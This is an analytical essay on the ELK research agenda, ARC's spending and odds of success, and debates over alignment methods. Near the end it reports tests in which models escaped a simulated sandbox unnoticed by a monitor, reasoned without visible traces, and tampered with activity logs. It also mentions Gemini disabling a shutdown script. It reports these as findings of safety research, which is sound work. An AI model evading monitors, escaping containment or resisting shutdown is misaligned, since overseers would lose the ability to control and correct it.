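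Christiano answered with a story about a cryptographer who finds that an attacker can sit between two people and intercept their messages. The cryptographer sets out to improve the way people exchange keys. A sceptic complains that this only addresses a detail, because the real difficulty is that security is hard. Christiano didn't object to looking for a deeper pattern, but he wanted examples to find it in. For every existing alignment proposal, he could describe a more basic reason it failed. Nobody had shown him one that avoided those problems but failed because of a sharp left turn.

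Christiano gives better advice on how to make progress, since a researcher can do little with an objection that doesn't identify what goes wrong. But the lack of examples is only weak evidence against Soares's view. If a problem appears only at the last stage of a plan, and every plan so far has failed at an earlier stage, nobody will have seen it.

Other replies to the essay suggest that much of the dispute is about how likely the sharp left turn is. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, thought it was unlikely, but agreed that if it happened as Soares described, the methods he favoured would mostly not help. Richard Ngo, another researcher Soares had criticised, gave Soares's view perhaps a 20% chance of being right.

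### Why Alice leaves and Bob stays

In December 2024, Wentworth returned to ELK in *The Field of AI Alignment* to explain why so few people keep working on problems like it. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on ELK, learns why it's hard, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same few months on debate between AI systems and gets some small but tangible results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob hasn't made progress on anything likely to decide whether humanity survives, but that is very hard to measure, while his results are easy to see. If enough newcomers follow the same paths, most of the field will end up working on easy topics, whether or not those topics matter.

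A third character, Carol, never gets as far as Alice. She notices that tampering with sensors can make a problem undetectable, which removes the feedback she would normally use to improve a method. She briefly wonders whether she could do without accurate sensor feedback, but she sees nowhere to start and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she may tell herself that a simpler version will still be useful, or that near-term AI will solve the hard version. Leike's plan would fit the second of these, although he gave reasons for it.

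Companies also select ideas. Wentworth imagines a chief executive called Sam who wants to win the race to build powerful AI and needs a safety strategy. Sam consults two experts, Eliezer and Paul, and adopts a version of Paul's views because they are easier to reconcile with racing. Paul is presumably Christiano, who posed ELK, so in this account selection favoured him even though it worked against ELK.

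Wentworth assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong things and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. He also concedes that, under his model, the easy topics could be the right ones. So we can't infer from Alice's departure whether ELK is important, because she would have left for the same reason if ELK had been a pointless puzzle.

Her failure is also weak evidence that ELK is impossible. Suppose a newcomer has a 5% chance of making progress in a few months on a hard but solvable problem, and no chance on an impossible one. If Alice starts out thinking ELK is equally likely to be either kind of problem, her failure should raise her estimate that it is impossible from 50% to about 51%. Fifty independent failures would raise it to about 93%. But newcomers who read the same report and try the same few ideas aren't independent, so fifty of their failures may provide only as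 much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

Other signs are more informative. If a problem is impossible, every proposal should keep failing on the same test case until somebody turns that case into a proof of impossibility. If it is badly posed, people should disagree about which answers are wrong, and each attempt to repair the definition should produce a different problem. If it is hard but solvable, researchers should be able to solve special cases first.

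ELK shows some signs of being a hard problem and some of being a badly posed one. ARC's human simulator is a counterexample to many proposals, but nobody has turned it into a proof that ELK can't be solved. Most of ARC's examples have clear right answers, though its researchers couldn't agree on when an unusual rescue of the diamond should count as an anomaly. Simple probes work in some special cases where the model's knowledge fits human concepts. ARC has also moved from the original question to narrower ones about estimating a network's behaviour, as researchers often do with a hard problem but would also do with a badly posed one.

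Some people tell the selection story in reverse, to explain the appeal of theory. A pseudonymous 2022 post, *elk shaving*, suggests that people enjoy worst-case ELK because a hundred pages of elaborate scenarios let them "make progress" and have very nuanced discussions. One commenter on Wentworth's essay likewise thought theory attracts newcomers because speculating is more fun than the drudgery of experiments. Both stories are plausible, but neither helps determine whether a topic is worth working on.

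Wentworth makes one testable claim, that researchers with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc often immediately see ways to approach the hard problems, and he recommends recruiting them. If he is right, they should produce results on problems like ELK that others can't. In his essay, he mentions a conference where he met people making progress, but he gives no example of a result.

### Partial solutions

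Another commenter thought that Alice had given up too early. Theory can sometimes prove that a whole class of solutions cannot exist, and the commenter would drop ELK and debate if anyone had such a proof. Without one, the commenter argued, researchers should keep trying imperfect methods on real models and combine those that help. As examples of progress, the commenter cited work by Stephen Casper and colleagues on training models to resist persistent harmful behaviour, and a paper by Akbir Khan and colleagues in which debates with more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. The aim would be an AI safe enough to help with the next round of alignment research.

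The commenter compared ELK to the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every case, but people can still find fast methods for restricted kinds of case. Someone else added that worst-case ELK might have no solution even if some method works on a large class of AI systems, such as neural networks.

The comparison is fair about what theory has ruled out, but a delivery company can add up the length of a route and see whether it is acceptable. ELK is unusual because when a reporter answers a question that nobody can check, the developer can't tell whether the method handles that case. Combining methods that fail in different ways would help, because a disagreement would warn the developer that at least one may be wrong. ARC's emergency plan combined many reporters in this way.

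A more hostile commenter called theoretical work on alignment a castle in the clouds. They argued that early theorists relied on loose analogies with evolution and on simplifying assumptions, such as AI with unlimited computing power, and that many carried on after neural networks turned out to be different. The commenter's main example was worst-case ELK. They complained that it isn't based on the properties of any AI system that could plausibly exist, and that its worst-case framing rules out basing it on one.

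The commenter's criticism is too strong, since ARC allowed only plausible counterexamples and posed the problem for networks trained by gradient descent. One early reader found the report unusually well motivated from a mainstream machine learning perspective. But the commenter has a point about ARC's main test case, since no commercial model is a Bayes net.

### What a toy counterexample can show

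ARC often rejected ideas very quickly. In one post, ARC restates approaches to ELK that several researchers, including Shah, had proposed, and for each gives one or two counterexamples that Christiano thought would break it. How much such a counterexample matters depends on what the method was supposed to do. If gradient descent could produce a model like the one described, the counterexample refutes the claim that the method works on every model gradient descent could produce, but it doesn't show how common such models are.

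In its argument about complexity, for example, ARC assumes that the direct translator's dictionary will eventually become larger than the human simulator's model of a person. Nobody has measured these sizes in a large commercial model, but experiments on smaller models give some idea. The simple probes that found the right answers in quirky models needed about one weight for each number in an activation, a few thousand at most, so the dictionary can be very short for questions about arithmetic and similar subjects.

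The CCS probes that learned a fictional character's opinion were as simple as probes for truth, so a human simulator may only have to read off beliefs that the model already represents. The experiments corrected ARC's picture of both translating and simulating, because both can be simple. A penalty on complexity might therefore not separate them, though for a different reason from the one ARC gave.

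ARC's toy cases have been more useful for identifying which failures to look for than for predicting how severe those failures would be. Probes did pick up other people's opinions, and the student models in OpenAI's weak-to-strong study did copy their supervisors' errors. But larger students copied fewer of those errors, which the idea of a human simulator gave no reason to expect.

### Tests on current models

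Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, an ambition close to ARC's, but they gave it up in 2025. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself a "big convert to probes" and described them as a boring technique that works. According to his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, Nanda no longer sees a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level or superhuman ones.

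*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains what changed the team's mind. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress mainly by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct a model's activations. The reconstruction error fell, but the researchers couldn't say what a lower error would let anyone do. They learned more when they tested the autoencoders on a task. For instance, they had predicted that classifiers built from these features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false.

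The team now wants each project to have a *proxy task*, an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards a real goal. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that was going to shut it down, the researchers started by reading its written reasoning. Searching its activations for a desire to survive might have taken months. The model seemed confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority over allowing the shutdown. Once the researchers made clear in the instructions that the shutdown came first, Gemini always complied.

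Leike had proposed a test of this kind for something very close to ELK. Researchers take a good answer, such as a piece of code, and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They train a model to tell the two versions apart, to measure how well it can recognise the flaw. Then they ask the model for a written critique and count how often it mentions the flaw. If it recognises 90% of the flaws but mentions only 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points. A large gap would mean that the model can recognise problems that it doesn't report.

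His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that the model might learn to recognise what looks like a flaw to people, and then both measurements would miss the same things. Leike replied that people can check why a planted flaw makes an answer worse, but conceded that this isn't truly ground truth. He also raised a version of ARC's problem himself. A belief that researchers find in a model's activations might only be the belief of some smart person the model is imitating, rather than the best the model could offer.

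Nanda and colleagues accept that proxy tasks can mislead. For example, a lie detector that only catches models writing "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss strategic deception. They hold work on toy models and tiny language models to a higher standard, because the results may be quirks that don't generalise. They are also sceptical of long-term bets without clear milestones. They would usually wait for better models when current ones allow only very poor tests, and Christiano warns against this kind of delay.

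ARC's competitions for estimating the output of random networks do have clear milestones. But Nanda's team could ask ARC what a lower error would let anyone do, a question the team came to ask about its own work. ARC hopes to train models against rare disasters, which is a partial answer. Nanda's team says it would welcome a very complicated method, even complete reverse-engineering, if it demonstrably worked on an important task.

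Ngo objected that this way of choosing projects would have ruled out some of the best science. Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and he doubted they would have found those theories if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Shah replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from modest steps, and that many people don't believe survival depends on understanding intelligence from first principles. Nanda's team grants that undirected research might produce the most important discoveries and thinks some of the field should pursue it, but expects researchers to do too much of it anyway because they enjoy it.

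### What would change their minds

Several disagreements about facts lie behind these arguments about method.

| Question | Who expects what | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI suddenly outgrow the methods that kept it safe? | Soares thinks so; Shah thinks it unlikely | Whether reporters trained on earlier models still work after a large gain in ability |
| Will the first dangerous AI resemble current models? | Nanda's team expects a rough resemblance if it arrives soon | Whether safety methods keep working from one generation of models to the next |
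| Can people explain large networks in time? | Christiano thinks it worth betting on; Nanda doubts it | A mechanistic explanation of a trained network that beats simpler methods at a useful task |
| Can AI take over the hardest alignment research? | Leike was optimistic; Christiano thinks people may struggle to check the results | Whether AI systems report the flaws they can recognise, and whether people can catch a model trained to lie |

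Leike described an experiment for the last row. Researchers would train a model to lie consistently in pursuit of a harmless goal, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase, and see how much help the model needed to get past every check. Needing a lot of help would be reassuring, because it would suggest that consistent lying is hard and that ordinary training is unlikely to produce it by accident.

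Christiano would change his mind about Soares's objection if somebody described a computation that a reporter couldn't follow, or gave a precise argument that such computations exist. Soares asks for much more. He would consider it an enormous advance to build a very capable AI that reliably pursued even a simple chosen goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, and he thinks truth is a harder target. Researchers couldn't safely test a method for making an AI pursue a chosen goal on the kind of AI he worries about.

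Most current experiments would be unlikely to persuade Wentworth. When a commenter listed model organisms, the study of how networks generalise, robust reward models and better human oversight as promising topics, he replied that such work, as people actually do it, is basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people, though some of it might help to convince politicians and the public. He still sees a role for experiments. He wants researchers to make claims about how AI systems represent concepts, test those claims on many existing systems, and prove theorems that extend them to new kinds of system. ARC has a similar aim for its explanations, and Nanda's team could run the tests.

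Researchers could test a milder form of Soares's prediction now by training a reporter on one version of a model, giving the model much more training, new tools or a month of its own notes, and checking whether the old reporter still answers correctly. If the reporter's accuracy fell sharply while the model improved, Soares would have the kind of example Christiano asked for. If the reporter stayed accurate through several such changes, that would be weak evidence against his prediction, because he expects the decisive jump to be larger than any the researchers could try.

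## What the research cost and what it was worth at the stated odds

The theory work cost little at first. From March to December 2021, ARC spent $153,352 and had two employees, according to Siviq, a website that republishes American nonprofits' tax filings. The ELK report was its main output. Christiano worked 60 hours a week as president without pay. If ARC had paid him at the rate it paid Hilton, its president in 2024, its spending for those ten months would have nearly tripled.

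### Separating theory from evaluations

ARC's later totals overstate the cost of theory because they also include ARC Evals, a separate team that tested what AI models could do. ARC Evals became an independent nonprofit, METR, in 2024.

In 2022 ARC spent $1.4 million and had eight employees, according to Intellispect. That spending presumably includes most of the prize money for ELK proposals and perhaps some early evaluations work. In 2023 spending rose to $6.27 million and staff to 28, according to Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center*, but these figures cover both the theory and evaluations teams. Most of the growth was probably in evaluations. The theory team hired two people that year and hosted five visitors, while the evaluations team received $1.85 million from a single grant.

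ARC's 2024 filing, also on Siviq, lists theory separately, at $1.88 million of $9.05 million in total spending. ARC transferred $4.48 million to METR when the teams separated. The remaining programme spending implies that evaluations cost about another $2.2 million before the split was complete in May, more than theory cost all year. Charging all $0.53 million of management and fundraising to theory would raise its cost to $2.4 million.

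| Year | All of ARC | Employees | Theory (estimate) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, from March | $0.15 million | 2 | $0.15 million | Everything ARC spent |
| 2022 | $1.4 million | 8 | Up to $1.4 million | Everything ARC spent |
| 2023 | $6.27 million | 28 | Up to $2.4 million | Assumes theory cost no more than in 2024 |
| 2024 | $9.05 million | 38 | $1.9–2.4 million | Without and with all the overhead |

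On these assumptions, theory cost at most about $6.4 million over the four years, while ARC as a whole spent $16.9 million. If theory kept costing $2.4 million a year, the total would reach roughly $11 million by the end of 2026. It could be higher, since Christiano planned to expand the team quickly after he returned.

Two early grants show that ARC needed little money to keep going. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, recommended $265,000 in March 2022 and, that November, another $1.25 million over two years. Both grants were for general support, so ARC could have spent some of the money on evaluations.

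METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. That is three to four times what ARC spent on theory. METR is only a rough comparison, because it mostly measures what AI systems can do and doesn't try to align them. ARC's budget leaves out the experiments on hidden knowledge that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others paid for. Those experiments are part of the wider ELK bet, but the companies don't publish their costs separately.

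### What else the researchers could have done

Most of the money spent on theory went to people. In 2024 ARC paid Hilton and the four people it listed as researchers about $1.1 million between them, well over half the cost of the programme. For researchers like these, the opportunity cost is the best other work they could have done.

The evaluations team's work is one example, because it started in the same organisation and produced results much sooner. In 2023 the team tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic. By ARC's account, it also helped several organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop policies for managing risk. No developer has adopted anything comparable from the theorists.

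That doesn't mean the theorists should have joined METR, since people who are good at estimating the behaviour of random networks may be ordinary at testing AI agents. METR could also raise money without them. It took in $13.6 million in 2024, probably about a third of it from ARC, so a few more staff might not have made much difference. David Matolcsi found another alternative when he left ARC in 2025 and went to work for the European AI Office.

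Christiano's time is harder to replace. From 2024 to 2026 he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He chose that job even though he probably understood ARC's plans better than anyone else. In 2026 he chose to come back, although he could have had a large role in government or at an AI company.

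Neither choice by itself is much evidence of the theory's value, since people also change jobs because a post opens up or somebody else can take over. While Christiano was away, ARC made what one of its researchers called its fastest progress since at least 2022. His absence may have slowed the theory less than one might expect, which makes it less clear how much his return will add.

He hasn't given up the alternatives entirely. *Returning to ARC* mentions he still works for CAISI one day a week and may do more advising later. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI.

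Christiano's lectures in November 2026 make a good case for spending more time on those roles. He said that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance would be "something like a coin flip". He thinks developers should probably slow down now. He discussed measures including transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, none of which has to wait for ARC's mathematics. Few people are better placed to push for them. He acknowledges that there is a lot of other urgent work but thinks the safety community undervalues work like ARC's.

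### From 20% to 19.6%

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. To succeed, ARC would have to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently. Its methods would also have to work on models trained on real-world data, and the explanations would have to give good estimates of a model's behaviour, including answers that sampling could never provide. If each of these three steps had a 46% chance once the previous one had succeeded, the overall chance would be about 10% (0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 ≈ 0.10).

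Including some smaller ways in which ARC might help, Christiano expects its work over the next few years to reduce takeover risk by "a couple percent". His example is a fall from 20% to 19.6%. That is 0.4 percentage points, or 2% of the original risk:

(20 − 19.6) / 20 = 0.02

He doesn't publish the steps between the 10% and the 2%, but it is easy to find numbers that fit. Suppose that success would halve the risk, and that ARC's work now makes the difference in 40% of the cases where it succeeds. In the other 60%, somebody else would have found the method in time, perhaps with the help of AI. Then:

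0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02

The 0.5 and the 0.4 are illustrative. Christiano says only that success would cut the risk "by a lot" and that working now makes success significantly more likely. With those two numbers fixed, the result depends on the chance of success:

| Chance that ARC succeeds | Relative cut in risk | Takeover risk, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 19.2% |
| 10% | 2% | 19.6% |
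| 1% | 0.2% | 19.96% |

Matolcsi has reported that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success. His own estimate was much lower, though he thought ARC might still find a useful technique along the way. The insiders' figures may be too high because people who stop believing in the plan tend to leave, as Matolcsi did. But he was writing about the 2025 version of the plan. When Christiano posted his answers in 2026, Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond. Nobody has published a comparable outside estimate for the new plan.

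Three more years at $2.4 million a year would cost $7.2 million. Even the bottom row of the table, a cut of 0.04 percentage points, amounts to a 1 in 2,500 chance of preventing a takeover. If a takeover killed one person in ten, or 800 million people, that chance would save 320,000 lives on average, at about $23 each. Almost any serious safety project looks excellent by this standard, so a funder can't use the calculation to choose among projects.

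Comparing ELK with other projects is more useful. At Christiano's odds, another project with the same people and money would be a better choice if it cut takeover risk by more than 2% on average. If ELK had only a 1% chance of success, the other project would need to cut the risk by more than 0.2%. A one in fifty chance of cutting the risk by a tenth would match that 0.2%, and many researchers working on more practical methods would say their own projects are at least that good.

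The 40% matters as much as the chance of success and gets less attention. ARC's problem is mathematical, and Christiano says in his lectures that AI has already begun to automate mathematics. ARC is hiring an engineer to automate as much of its work as possible. Automation makes success more likely, but it could also make people's current work less important if AI systems could soon reproduce it in a few weeks. Even with Christiano's 10% chance of success, if ARC's current work made the difference in only 10% of successes, the risk would fall from 20% to 19.9%.

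Christiano expects the work done now to keep its value because AI systems may still be bad at conceptual research when people most need it. An AI that is very good at proving theorems might still need someone to tell it which theorem would help. Some of ARC's progress since 2021 has been conceptual, such as replacing the original question about honest reporters with a target researchers can measure.

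### Why these odds don't apply to 2021

The 10% figure from 2026 is for an automated search for explanations, a plan ARC hadn't yet developed in 2021, so it can't be used as ARC's chance of success when it started. In 2021 ARC wanted a worst-case method for training an honest reporter. Christiano's 50% was the chance that such a method exists, not the chance that ARC would find it.

The 2026 figure also reflects five years of results that researchers in 2021 didn't have. No training strategy survived, which should lower the estimate, but ARC learned to beat sampling on some random networks, which should raise it. Researchers in 2021 also had at least five more years to work with than those starting in 2026, but far less help from AI. It isn't obvious which of these differences matters most.

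The early bet was also much smaller. ARC spent about $150,000 on a first attempt rather than committing $11 million in 2021, and it and its funders could then decide each year whether to continue. The first year is defensible if the problem was worth a close look by a few very able people. The later years are harder to defend, because by then ARC knew that its first ideas had failed.

ARC has since made it easier to tell when to stop. The game between builder and breaker could continue with every new proposal, but if the current plan is going to fail, it may well fail within a year. Suppose ARC plans to spend $2.4 million a year for three years and has an even chance of learning after the first year that the plan won't work. If it would stop on learning this, its expected cost falls from $7.2 million to $4.8 million. Stopping would also free its researchers for other work two years sooner.

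### Good methods, badly used

Christiano gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. That leaves a 70–80% chance that the methods could work in principle. Even then, he thinks it fairly likely that companies will use adequate methods badly and AI will take over, which is the basis of his own objection to projects like ARC.

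A reader pointed out that this seems hard to reconcile with an overall takeover risk of 20–30%. Christiano replied that breakdown wouldn't make takeover certain, because people might find new methods or agree not to build AI they can't control. The two figures are similar by coincidence.

The division matters because a backup mainly helps when the original methods can't work. Suppose half of the 20% takeover risk comes from methods breaking down and half from developers using adequate methods badly. If ARC's success halved only the first part, then with the same illustrative 40%, the risk would fall to 19.8%, so ARC's work would be worth half as much. ARC's methods might also help with the second part, for example by making it obvious that a model was misbehaving. But a company that skimps on the monitoring it already has might skimp on ARC's methods too, especially if they meant training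 a new model from scratch.

In an essay recruiting people for ARC, Christiano says there is enough danger in the worlds where existing methods could work that technical people should, by default, work on reducing it. He is therefore arguing for theory as an exception to that default.

An exception is reasonable for a team of about ten. Many people already work on existing methods, so ten more would probably add little there, but they would make up most of ARC. If half the takeover risk comes from bad implementation, the ten would have to prevent 4% of it to match Christiano's estimate for ARC, which seems like a lot for a small team. But if ARC's chance of success is only 1%, the ten would have to prevent 0.4%, which a good team might manage by fixing one serious weakness in how the leading companies monitor their models.

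The argument is stronger against Christiano's own choice, because his positions let him influence how companies use existing methods in ways that most mathematicians can't. His return may still be right, because ARC might depend on him just as heavily, but it means giving up some of that influence, on top of the salary ARC would pay another theorist.

One of Christiano's critics sees no current alignment technique with a chance of scaling much further, and thinks most so-called alignment research is just more reinforcement learning in situations loosely related to good behaviour. Christiano counts that kind of work among existing techniques and thinks it more likely to help. If the critic is right, 20–30% is much too low and the world needs a backup more than Christiano thinks, but that doesn't make ARC's backup more likely to work.

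### Whether the need has grown

For several years developers have had a partial substitute for ELK, because a monitor can often detect a model's plans by reading its written reasoning. In May 2026, Jordan Taylor, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote that oversight still seemed "pretty decent", since people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did bad things. But AISI also warned that much of this oversight depended on conditions that were likely to weaken, and advised investing in newer techniques as fallbacks.

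AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several of those foundations were weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes AISI's tests of how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best model AISI had tested. Any reasoning the model does on such problems stays in its activations, which a monitor that reads text can't see.

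Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when AISI told them to, but they struggled to keep this up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI hasn't measured how often models leave things out without instructions.

In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. A newer model from a developer AISI didn't name scored 32% on the same measure. The monitor caught almost every escape that required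 the most complicated actions.

Developers have seen similar changes. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they had information that they were being monitored. However, an earlier OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor and that more reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in the largest models of the time. The later changes could still have other causes, such as models needing to write less because they can do more without written reasoning.

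AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but their written reasoning remained transparent when they did. But AISI sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

All this makes it more valuable to get knowledge out of a model without relying on what it writes. A model that solves a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning has the kind of latent knowledge that ELK aims to elicit. In most of AISI's tests, though, people could check what had happened, because they knew the answers to the maths problems and could see whether a model had left the sandbox. The results provide little evidence about questions nobody can check, or about whether models answer as human simulators.

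They also don't justify simply raising the estimate of ARC's value. Christiano gave his 20–30% before AISI published its report, but he had been following the same trends closely, so he may already have allowed for some of this. And if written reasoning becomes useless within a year or two, developers will need a replacement before ARC is likely to have one. They already have probes and tools that turn activations into text. These are unreliable, but researchers can improve them on current models, and the decline of written reasoning has so far benefited this work more than ARC's. ARC's work would become much more valuable if those tools failed too, for example because models learned representations that no probe or description could capture.
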